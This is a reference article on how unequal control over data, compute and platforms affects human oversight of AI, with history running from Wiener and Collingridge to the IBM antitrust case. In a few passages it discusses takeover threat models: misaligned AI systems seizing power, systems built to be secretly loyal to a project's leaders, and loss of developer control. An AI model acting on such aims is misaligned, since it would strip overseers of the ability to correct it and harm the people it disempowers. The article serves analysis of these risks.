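# Unequal control over data, compute and platforms, and what it means for human oversight of AI

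## Control over data, compute and platforms, and what oversight is

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on data, computing hardware and the digital platforms through which software reaches its users, and a small number of companies and states hold most of all three. Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system, or the organisation behind it, with the authority and means to correct or stop it. The concentration of these resources affects oversight because correcting a system can require resources that the overseer may not control. A hospital that wants a faulty diagnostic model changed usually has to ask the vendor that trained it. The vendor may rent its computers from a much larger company, and a regulator that wants to examine either company needs its records and often its engineers' help.

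### Data, compute and platforms

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters step by step until it performs well. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to training: data, algorithms and compute. All three require skilled people. Data is what the model learns from. Much of it is text and images from the internet, and some is labels, demonstrations and ratings that people are paid to produce. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a model. Compute is the specialised chips that run those procedures and the data centres that house the chips.

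Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The usual unit for stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by comparing how many operations they can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Developers also need compute after training, to run the copies of the model that answer users' requests. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training.

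A platform is a service that others must go through to reach users, data or software, such as a search engine, an app store, a social network or a cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* traces the layers of technology behind a request to ChatGPT for a joke. ChatGPT is an application that calls on a model, GPT-4 in this example. The model runs on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, which uses chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Platforms that the public uses directly also collect data from what people type, click and post. The think tank Brookings argues that internet companies that grew up on open networks learned to control data, distribution and markets, and now lead the development of AI.

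Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that a supplier can decline to deliver, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model without taking it from its holder. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips are easy to detect, that their capacity is easy to measure, and that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. They conclude that governments can act on AI through compute more readily than through data or algorithms, and they list further centralisation of power among the risks of doing so. The difference between compute and data is smaller when the data has never left its holder, because a platform can withhold its users' search histories as firmly as it can withhold chips.

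### Owning, using, excluding and setting the rules

"Controlling" a resource can mean owning it, being able to use it, excluding others from it, or setting the rules for its use. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, used fisheries to show that people can hold some of these powers without the others. Salmon fishers with permits in Alaska could fish and sell their permits, but had no direct part in making the rules. On Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, net crews set rules for where each net could stand, but had no say over who came to fish. Cod fishers in Newfoundland ran a lottery for fishing spots and admitted only locals to it, so they could set rules and exclude others, but they could not sell either power. Members of a lobster cooperative in Ascension Bay, Mexico, held both powers and could sell them, and Schlager and Ostrom reserve the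 word "owner" for people in that position.

Control over AI compute is divided in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, although both owned very little of that hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, so in the fishery's terms they are authorised users on a very large scale. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with SpaceX's own AI laboratory.

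An actor can cut others off from a resource without owning it. Governments, for example, use export controls to block foreign sales of chips they do not own. Legislatures can also set rules without ownership, as can investors, though less visibly. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), from the British think tank Common Wealth, describes large technology companies using venture capital to get preferential access to AI start-ups' knowledge and steer their research without buying them. Ownership itself is not always clear. Outside investors may own part of a data centre that carries a technology company's name. Epoch AI counts rented compute under the cloud company that supplies it, and warns against reading its ownership figures as a statement of anyone's financial assets.

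### Barnett's three kinds of concentration

The word "concentrated" is also ambiguous. Matthew Barnett's short online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024) separates three meanings. Development is concentrated if a handful of companies or governments produce most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated if few companies host models and offer access to them. Concentrated development need not lead to concentrated provision, since a developer could license one model to hundreds of hosts. Control is concentrated if few people direct what the systems do. In Barnett's extreme case, every major AI system obeys the direct orders of the US president. At the other extreme, billions of users each set their own tasks. In October 2024, Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated, found moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, and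 thought control was more diffuse.

People who do not distinguish between building, hosting and directing AI models can contradict each other while both are right, because one is counting developers and the other is counting users. Barnett's larger worry is misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals at odds with human values. A common fear is that all powerful AIs might in effect merge into a single agent and seize power. Barnett argues that this fear assumes concentrated control. If a few companies build and host the models but many people direct them to different ends, the models are less likely to share a single aim, so the number of developers is not enough to judge the risk.

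A reader commenting on Barnett's essay objected that the three form a chain of dependency: whoever develops or hosts the models can cut off everybody else, and in a period of very rapid AI progress probably would. Barnett replied by comparing this to renting servers from Amazon. Amazon has the final say over the machines in its cloud, but it depends on its customers' payments and could not use all the machines itself, so it gives customers wide discretion over what they run. Contracts and law could protect users further, as they protect bank customers from their bank. He conceded that appearances might be misleading, and that a government able to nationalise AI might turn out to have been in control all along. In his view, that would be a factual mistake about who was in control and would not invalidate the distinction.

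In the fishery terms, Barnett's users can use the models, but the host can still exclude them. His explanation of why a host would rarely do so holds as long as renting out its machines pays better than anything else it could do with them. It is weaker for a host whose own AI work has become worth more than the rent. Users can also give the instructions and still not be in control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that the leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them.

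### Measuring concentration

Two measures are in common use. One is the combined share of the largest holders, often the largest five. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The other measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, for which one squares each holder's percentage share and adds up the results:

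HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, this measure of market concentration approaches zero when a market has many firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 when one firm holds the whole market. American competition authorities consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

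Squaring shares gives large holders extra weight, and an invented example of two markets shows why this is useful. In both markets, the five largest companies together hold 71% and another 29 companies hold 1% each. In the more even market, the five hold 25%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 9%. In the lopsided market, they hold 55%, 4%, 4%, 4% and 4%.

- Even market: 625 + 225 + 144 + 100 + 81 + 29 = 1,204
- Lopsided market: 3,025 + 16 + 16 + 16 + 16 + 29 = 3,118

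Five companies hold the same combined share in both markets, but the even market counts as moderately concentrated and the lopsided one as highly concentrated. When all firms in a market are the same size, the index is 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so five equal firms give 2,000. The even market is therefore about as concentrated as one with eight equal firms, and the lopsided market about as concentrated as one with three.

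The difference matters in merger law. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves either an index above 1,800 or a merged firm with more than 30% of the market. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. The leader of the lopsided market would trigger the presumption by buying a company with a 1% share, which would raise the index by 110 points (2 × 55 × 1). In the even market, the companies with 15% and 12% could merge without triggering it, because the index would rise by 360 points to 1,564 and their joint share would be 27%.

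Both measures cover only one resource and one kind of control at a time. An index of who owns AI compute would differ from an index of who uses it, and neither would show a government's power to block sales or the influence of a chip designer that all five of the largest owners rely on.

### What oversight is, and who oversees whom

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its workings, its output or its setting create a risk. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Monitoring fails if the overseer never receives the relevant signals, misses them or misreads them. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the skill or permission to act, or if no workable action exists. Some arrangements make a person responsible for preventing harm without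 giving them the power to do it, and Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control.

Oversight is different from approving every output. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an overseer stands outside the ordinary chain of decision and can step in without handling each case, while a person who rubber-stamps a machine's outputs provides no meaningful oversight. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes a formality when reviewers lack good evidence, time to weigh it or the power to step in, or when stepping in would change nothing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a list of requirements that also includes the overseer's self-control and fitting intentions. An employee whose productivity target rewards quick acceptance of the machine's answers may have the evidence and authority but still lack fitting intentions.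 Related ideas appear in earlier work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the technology scholar David Collingridge.

The word "oversight" is used for three relationships. A person oversees a system, as when a radiologist checks an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans and overrides it when it is wrong. A company oversees its own models by tracking their errors, retraining them, limiting their use or withdrawing them. An outside body, such as a regulator or a court, oversees the company and can require changes that the company would not have made by itself. *Human oversight of AI systems*, in the legal journal In Principle, explains that the EU's AI Act divides the work similarly among providers (who develop AI systems), deployers (who use them in their own work) and supervisory authorities.

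Gaube and colleagues also distinguish layers of oversight: real-time correction of single outputs, systemic work such as retraining, and compliance with law and contracts. But the compliance officer they describe works for the hospital that uses the AI tool. Many checks can therefore still depend on one employer, so the outside body needs separate treatment.

The radiologist's case shows how the three relations depend on each other. The radiologist can reject one report but cannot retrain the model. The hospital can suspend the tool and complain to the vendor. If the vendor does nothing, the hospital can switch to another vendor, if there is one, or a regulator can compel the vendor to act, if the regulator can establish what went wrong. When the market is concentrated in a few vendors, the hospital has fewer alternatives, and the regulator has fewer companies to watch but may have nobody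 else to ask how their systems work.

### Power over people and loss of control over AI

Warnings about "control" and AI refer to two different dangers. In one, people use AI to gain power over other people. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even over others' resistance. In their extreme case, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. All of this can happen while the AI works exactly as the people who control it intend.

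The other danger is that people lose control of the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places this loss at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It also describes a passive form, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define people as being in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through mere disruption, without any AI gaining it. They add that control is always relative to someone, so one group may have it in the same situation where another has lost it.

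Reducing the risk that developers lose control of an AI system can do nothing about the risk that people misuse it, or can make misuse worse. A more obedient system is less likely to escape its developers' control, but it is also more useful to a developer who wants to dominate others. People disagree about how the two risks relate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found eight speakers who saw human misuse as the danger because, in their view, AI systems are tools with no will of their own, and seven who feared that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control. Part of the dispute was whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it. There is a good case that misuse can add to that risk. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned systems or the people in charge of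 them seize power. A small group that replaced its human staff with AI would also have removed the people best placed to notice the AI going wrong.

A company may thus firmly control its models while nobody outside controls the company. It is also possible for a regulator to have full legal authority over a company that can no longer steer its own systems. For any such arrangement, one has to ask who can correct whom, and how.

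## Ideas of human control over machines and technology, 1947 to 1980

When hardly any computers existed, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was already asking who would control automatic machines. During the Second World War he worked on predicting aircraft paths so that anti-aircraft guns could hit their targets. After the war he gave the name cybernetics to the general study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner and the technology scholar David Collingridge asked similar questions about whole technologies that no single person operates, such as nuclear power and the motor car.

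### Wiener and the governing machine

In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from the introduction to his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) pictured a fast computer as the central nervous system of an automatic plant. Thermometers and photoelectric cells would supply its readings, motors would carry out its instructions, and gauges would report back what the motors had done. He thought the automatic factory needed only an engineering effort like the one that had produced wartime radar. He expected such factories to devalue the human brain in routine decisions, as the steam shovel had devalued the human arm. He objected to judging them by the money they saved.

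Wiener did not think scientists could hold the technology back, because if the conscientious ones stopped, the work would pass to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He took his concerns to leaders of the CIO, an American trade union federation. They listened with sympathy, but he found that union officials were used to disputes over wages and working conditions and were unprepared for larger questions about technology. He could recommend only that a large public should understand the work, and that scientists should keep to fields remote from war and exploitation. Some people hoped that cybernetics would improve the understanding of society enough to outweigh "the incidental contribution we are making to the concentration of power". Writing in 1947, Wiener called that a very slight hope, and added that power always collects in the hands of the most unscrupulous. He gave no evidence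 for this last claim, but his fear does not depend on it, because a machine that lets a few people do the work of many adds to its owners' power even if they are decent.

*Cybernetics* came out in October 1948. Within ten weeks Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, had reviewed it in Le Monde under a headline about a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first public reactions to the book and notes that almost no machine in the world then deserved to be called a computer. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect data on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out the most probable course of events. With such machines, the state would be the best-informed player in every economic and political contest. It could, without violence, make all the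 other players choose between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

Dubarle did not expect this soon, because people react to events and to each other, which changes the rules of the game while the machine is calculating. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American election. He thought predictions would become stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people willingly left their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. The governing machine would therefore work best in a society that was already very unequal in knowledge or authority.

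Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length and agreed that the danger it described was real. He feared that one person or a small group would use the machine to tighten their hold on everyone else, though he thought it far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. Rulers could also govern without it, using techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. In the 1954 edition he judged that a kind of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of machine-like groups of men who made policy by a mechanical technique.

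Wiener extended the point to corporations, armies and government bureaus, which he called machines of flesh and blood. He considered a person used as a cog in an organisation to be fully part of a machine. The historian Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint, recalls that Wiener protested in the first edition against organisations in which all orders come from above and none go back up. Such an organisation has the same defect as a motor without a gauge, because the people at the top cannot learn what their orders have done.

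### Control as feedback

By 1960 Wiener was more worried about machines that escape their makers' control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common reassurance that people can always step in and change a machine's course because it can produce only what they have put into it. His example was machines that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest score. A learning machine also reviewed its past games from time to time and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the features but could not foresee the resulting weights or tactics.

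Speed made this worse, because a machine no cleverer than its operator may still finish its task before the operator has understood what it is doing, and criticism after that is useless. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts to seeing a wall only after the car has hit it. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to develop as fast as the machines' performance.

Wiener's argument rests on the idea that human action works by feedback, in which people act, observe the result and adjust what they do next. Control therefore requires information as well as the power to change a machine's course, because an overseer who lacks information has no grounds for using that power. Wiener drew a comparison with two medical conditions. Paralysis takes away a patient's ability to move. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up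 because the muscles and tendons send no signals about the body's position. An overseer with an off switch but no timely reports is like the ataxic patient, while one who receives every report but has no authority is like the paralysed patient.

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner keeps full legal power over the factory but may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. The surplus would reach 70,000 bottles after one week and about 1.8 million after six months. If the daily surplus doubled, the owner would have to find out in half the time to keep the loss the same.

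Wiener wrote that when a machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. The owner of the bottle factory, for example, wanted profit but asked the machine for output. A machine trained on war games could make a more serious mistake of the same kind by winning on points even if the nation did not survive. But choosing the right purpose in advance takes foresight, and people need feedback because they lack that foresight, so it is a poor substitute for being able to intervene.

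Wiener added that trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is slower. His example of a slow process was the progress of science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so a single scientist sees only a small part of what the work leads to. A legislature that takes years to change a rule and a company that changes its product every month would have the same mismatch in speed.

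The bottle factory example covers only a loss that falls on the machine's owner, who will stop the machine on learning of the loss. If the factory were instead ruining its neighbours' water, the owner might learn of the damage in time and still keep the machine running, so control would depend on people who do not own it.

### Technologies that favour concentrated power

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that the design of a technology can itself distribute power. One example is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut harvesting costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, an estimated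 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knew of nobody who claimed that this was a plot. Agricultural research had tended to favor large businesses for decades, and the machine's price and size added to their advantage.

A stronger claim is that some technologies are political by nature, and Winner distinguished two versions of it. A technology may require a certain distribution of power, as a car requires wheels, or it may be strongly compatible with one without requiring it. Advocates of solar energy, for example, said that small, scattered equipment suits a democratic society, not that it makes a society democratic. Winner's clearest example of a requirement is the atomic bomb, which is so lethal that it has to be under a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command, whatever the form of government. Democracies that have such bombs must try to keep this style of authority from spreading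 into the rest of public life.

In most cases, it is less clear whether a technology requires central control. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that railways needed large administrative hierarchies to run safely and on time. Winner accepted that large technical systems are highly compatible with central management, but left open whether they require it. He also noticed that people readily treat the question as settled, answering appeals to justice or workers' rights by saying that this is no way to run a railroad.

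What overseers can do depends on whether a technology requires concentrated control or is merely compatible with it. If it requires such control, outsiders can only try to hold the controllers to account; otherwise, a society could also spread control more widely. The same question applies to the large clusters of chips on which AI developers train their models. Winner thought that societies have the most freedom to make such choices when a technology first appears. Investment, equipment and habit then fix the early decisions in place, and the original flexibility disappears in practice.

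### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge built a theory on the way technologies lose flexibility as they develop. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" is that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become costly and slow.

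Croy puts the argument into the form of a logical dilemma:

- People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they appear.
- Early control fails because the predictions are unreliable.
- Late control fails because the technology has become rigid.
- Either way, control fails.

Collingridge called the two failures the prediction horn and the control horn, and illustrated them with the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution, lead in petrol, dependence on a fuel that would run out, or the effects on social life. Decades later, when everybody knew about these effects, the car was very hard to change.

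Some of the harm cars caused was already apparent in 1908. In July of that year, the MP Harold Cox complained in the British Parliament that fast cars raised dust and destroyed the surface of roads (Hansard, 1908). He asked the government to consider banning from public highways any car that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground. This would have limited the design of cars while the industry was still small. His example supports Collingridge's view of how open the choices were, but it also suggests that people can partly foresee a technology's harms.

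Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve prediction. A planner who knows the possible outcomes of a decision can weigh the gain from each (g) by its probability (p) and choose the option with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ

Collingridge denied that this works for a new technology. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people always make mistakes and can never fully justify a decision in advance. The planner of 1908 could not have assigned a probability to smog, because smog was not on the list of possible outcomes. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, where the outcomes and their probabilities are known. He therefore turned to the control horn and asked how people could keep a technology changeable until they had learned what it does.

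### Corrigible decisions and entrenchment

Collingridge's answer was to prefer corrigible decisions. As Croy quotes him, a decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can also remove quickly and cheaply. This requires monitoring, by which Collingridge meant continuously scrutinizing a decision's real consequences to find errors. He regarded making corrigible decisions, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open as three descriptions of the same policy, which he admitted is usually expensive.

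Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain the term control cost, which is the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. For decisions whose control cost is unknown in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money.

A technology becomes harder to control as it becomes entrenched, because other technologies, businesses and habits come to depend on it and must change with it. Collingridge identified four signs by which people could recognise an inflexible technology in advance: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he studied these signs in cases including nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

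These marks make mistakes more expensive. Suppose a power company expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra capacity in ten years. It can build one large station, which produces nothing until the tenth year, or ten small ones, finishing one each year. If demand stops growing after five years, a company building small stations can stop at five, all of them in use, but one building the large station must either abandon it half-built or finish it without needing it. If demand grows as expected, however, the large station may produce cheaper electricity, and the company that built small ones will have paid for flexibility it didn't use.

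Collingridge also used energy planning to illustrate the hedging circle, in which forecasts help to make themselves true. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume generous growth in demand and build for it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy, which makes the forecast look right, and planners then use it to justify more building. Genus and Stirling add that within this circle, expanding the existing system appears to carry a lower cost of error than decentralised supply or saving energy. Because the building programme has itself changed demand, an overseer could not find the mistake by watching demand and would have to compare the system with alternatives that the planners never built.

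### Competition, experts and vetoes

Collingridge thought that competition often narrowed the choice of technologies, although it might seem to reduce rigidity by giving people alternatives. Once companies or countries agree on what the future looks like, they compete to reach it first and stop examining other options. Several rivals can then be as committed to one technology as a monopolist would be. Counting competitors or calculating an index of their market shares does not reveal this shared commitment.

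Collingridge was equally wary of experts. Large organisations and governments commission much of the expertise on their own technologies, and he thought these experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical. Genus and Stirling describe three ways this bias goes undetected. Some interests can pay for far more expertise than others. A few experts may dominate a field, as in the 1930s, when the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead resulted in a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Official secrecy may also shield important facts from criticism. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, provided others could challenge them.

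This led Collingridge from studying the properties of a technology to studying the distribution of power. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he wrote that learning by trial and error needs "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". His model was incrementalism, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's theory that policy moves by small steps and the people it affects keep adjusting to one another. A group with a veto can refuse a large commitment that would bind everyone for decades, so it need not rely on the promoters to report their own errors.

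Vetoes can make entrenched technologies harder to remove. If every group can block a new power station, the owners of an old one can block its closure. A veto therefore protects outsiders best before society commits to a technology, because afterwards it can protect whoever benefits from leaving a mistake in place.

### Objections to Collingridge

Croy accepts that mistakes are inevitable but doubts that this alone is enough to decide what to do. The cost of corrigibility depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time needed to correct them. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor it. Yet a developer must decide how much to spend on finding and correcting errors, since it cannot spend everything on them. The errors may turn out to be trivial or rare. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a treatment for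 AIDS, a faster and less flexible course may be more reasonable.

Keeping options open has the same problem. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite. Only the number of good options matters, and Croy points out that recognising these takes some ability to predict. Collingridge had replied to this kind of objection that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. He was partly right. People can know a planned power station's lead time, unit size and capital cost before it opens, and can use them to rank its flexibility against that of other plans. The ranking does not show how much extra to pay for the more flexible plan, which is the question Croy asked.

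Croy argued that people need not make every technology corrigible, as long as some of the options they develop always are. This requires much less foresight, and ignorance about a technology's future is rarely complete. For example, a forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. Croy applied the idea to computers in education. Some programs of the time took over decisions from teachers, such as the marking of students' work, while others gave teachers better information and let them decide. He thought the programs that supported teachers were easier to correct, because a teacher can adapt to an unexpected case, and he wanted developers to pursue them as energetically as the others. His proposal depends on somebody having a reason to pay for the less favoured option, and the companies may have no such reason where a few of them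 decide what gets built.

Genus and Stirling defend Collingridge against readers who cite his dilemma and ignore the rest of his argument. In their reading, he offers a way to hold innovators to account without predicting the future, by asking whether a technology's development is currently open, inclusive, diverse, gradual, flexible and reversible. They also find serious gaps in his account, which does not explain how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how those people could influence decisions when others are much more powerful. The small steps he favored are also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for rapid, large-scale change. Genus and Stirling conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation, and that responsibility often means struggling against incumbent power.

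Later experience suggests that the dilemma is not absolute. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, industrial democracies have controlled many environmental and safety risks well, often after a delay. For example, they cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The article even lists civil nuclear power as a success, although Collingridge had treated it as the worst case. Knowledge of rare accidents was poor, but the risks were concentrated in a few facilities run by technically competent organisations. Operators could build in several layers of protection and learn from one another's failures, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Control was harder for diffuse and ill-defined technologies, a group in which the article includes artificial intelligence.

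Concentration can help an overseer, because a few large facilities are easier to watch than thousands of small ones. The nuclear case does not show that concentration is enough, since safety also depended heavily on competent operators and broad agreement on strict control. A good safety record also does not make a technology corrigible, or easy to change. A country may run its reactors safely for decades and still find them slow and expensive to replace.

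### Five conditions of control

This reference summarizes the arguments of Wiener and Collingridge, with some help from their critics, as five conditions that an overseer needs to meet. Neither man drew up such a list himself.

- Information about what a system is doing and what harm follows from it. Wiener's ataxic patient lacks it, as does anyone caught on Collingridge's prediction horn.
- Means to act, which include both the authority to demand a change and the practical ability to bring it about.
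- Enough time to understand the information and act on it before the harm is done. How much is enough depends on the speed of the system.
- Affordable correction. An overseer who knows what is wrong and has the power to change it may still leave it alone if too much else depends on it.
- Critics independent of the party being checked. Collingridge's remarks on experts and vetoes are the main source for this, though Wiener's appeal to the unions and the public points the same way.

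An overseer can meet some of these conditions and still fail. The owner of the bottle factory could stop production but learned too late that it was necessary. Harold Cox had information about fast cars at a time when a correction would have been cheap, but he could only ask the government to act. Legal duties of human oversight, introduced decades later, can give an overseer authority without ensuring that the other conditions are met. Unequal control over a technology makes this more likely because the overseer may depend on the company for records and engineers.

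## How computing, platforms and AI research became concentrated, 1964 to 2022

In 1964, a few very large companies seemed likely to one day supply computing to everybody else. From the late 1970s, cheap personal computers made that prediction look wrong for about twenty years. Web platforms and rented computers then concentrated computing again. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, added another reason to own large numbers of chips, and by 2022 companies trained most of the largest AI models.

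### The computer utility

In the mid-1960s a typical IBM computer rented for about $30,000 a month, so only large companies, universities and government agencies had one. Time-sharing let many people use the same computer from a distance, through a terminal and a telephone line. The computer switched between users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Martin Greenberger, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought companies would soon sell computing the way power companies sell electricity. He called such a company an information utility in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964).

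He expected these utilities to be very large. Nobody can store computation, so a utility needs enough machines for the busiest hour of the day, and it must also pay for an enormous supervising program before it serves its first customer. If private companies ran the industry, he wrote, one or two giants would probably dominate it, and a regulated monopoly might be better. He also noticed that the utility could earn money twice from the same purchase, by charging a fee for handling the payment and then selling the sales data.

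Grosch's law, an engineering rule of the time, also encouraged concentration. It held that a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost (Werbach, 2011, *The Network Utility*). If $1 million bought one unit of performance, ten companies that each spent that much on a computer would get ten units between them, while one company that spent $10 million on a single machine would get a hundred. In the 1960s the law made small computers look like a waste of money, though computer scientists had rejected it by the end of the century.

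Some engineers wanted rules before the industry grew. In *The Coming Computer Utility*, a RAND Corporation paper, Baran (1967) proposed allowing free exchange between systems, licensing professionals to protect private information, and removing the economic advantage that large companies would have.

A dispute over telephone lines had already shown why access mattered. Bunker Ramo supplied stock prices to terminals in brokers' offices, and in 1964 it developed a service that also let brokers trade and send each other messages. The telephone company AT&T and the telegraph company Western Union refused to lease it lines for the new service, arguing that carrying messages was their protected business. Western Union then launched an almost identical service. Bunker Ramo complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, but withdrew the product before the FCC ruled.

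Partly because of this dispute, the FCC opened an inquiry in 1966 into whether to regulate computing services. More than sixty organisations sent over three thousand pages of comments, and the FCC hired the Stanford Research Institute to analyse them. In 1971 it decided to leave data processing unregulated. It had counted more than eight hundred firms selling computer services, found that entering the market took little capital, and concluded that competition was working. But it allowed most telephone companies to offer data processing only through separate businesses. AT&T could not offer it at all, because a 1956 antitrust settlement confined it to regulated communications.

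Werbach credits this decision with stopping AT&T from dominating computing and giving the personal computer and the internet room to develop. He also thinks it left a gap, because the FCC had asked about privacy and fair access to communication lines but set both questions aside, and never squarely returned to whether computing services might one day need regulation. The FCC based its finding of healthy competition on the market around 1970, when computing services were still small and, in Collingridge's terms, easy to change.

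The computer utility did not arrive. Analysts had expected the time-sharing market to grow from $70 million in 1968 to more than $1 billion in 1973, but the recession of 1970–71 badly disrupted the industry. Researchers moved on to linking separate computers, which led to the internet.

### The IBM case and the personal computer

IBM was by far the largest computer maker of the 1960s. The government estimated that it took about 70% of annual revenue in the market for general-purpose computers. That share alone contributes 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far above today's 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market.

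In January 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM and asked the court to break it up. The department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) lists the main allegations. The government alleged that IBM shut out competitors by selling software and hardware together at a single price, and that it introduced "fighting machines" with unusually low expected profits in markets where rivals were gaining ground. It also alleged that IBM announced products it had reason to believe it could not deliver on time, so that customers would wait for them instead of buying from competitors.

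The trial began in May 1975 and ended in June 1981, with more than 104,000 pages of transcript. In January 1982 William Baxter, the official in charge of antitrust, dropped the case as without merit. American law allows a monopoly unless it is gained or kept by unlawful means, and Baxter found the evidence of unlawful means very weak, though he still thought IBM had a very substantial share of the market. Feder (1982) reported in the New York Times article *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* that Japanese manufacturers and American makers of compatible equipment had been wearing down IBM's dominance since the suit began. The government had spent up to $13.4 million on the case, which lasted almost thirteen years.

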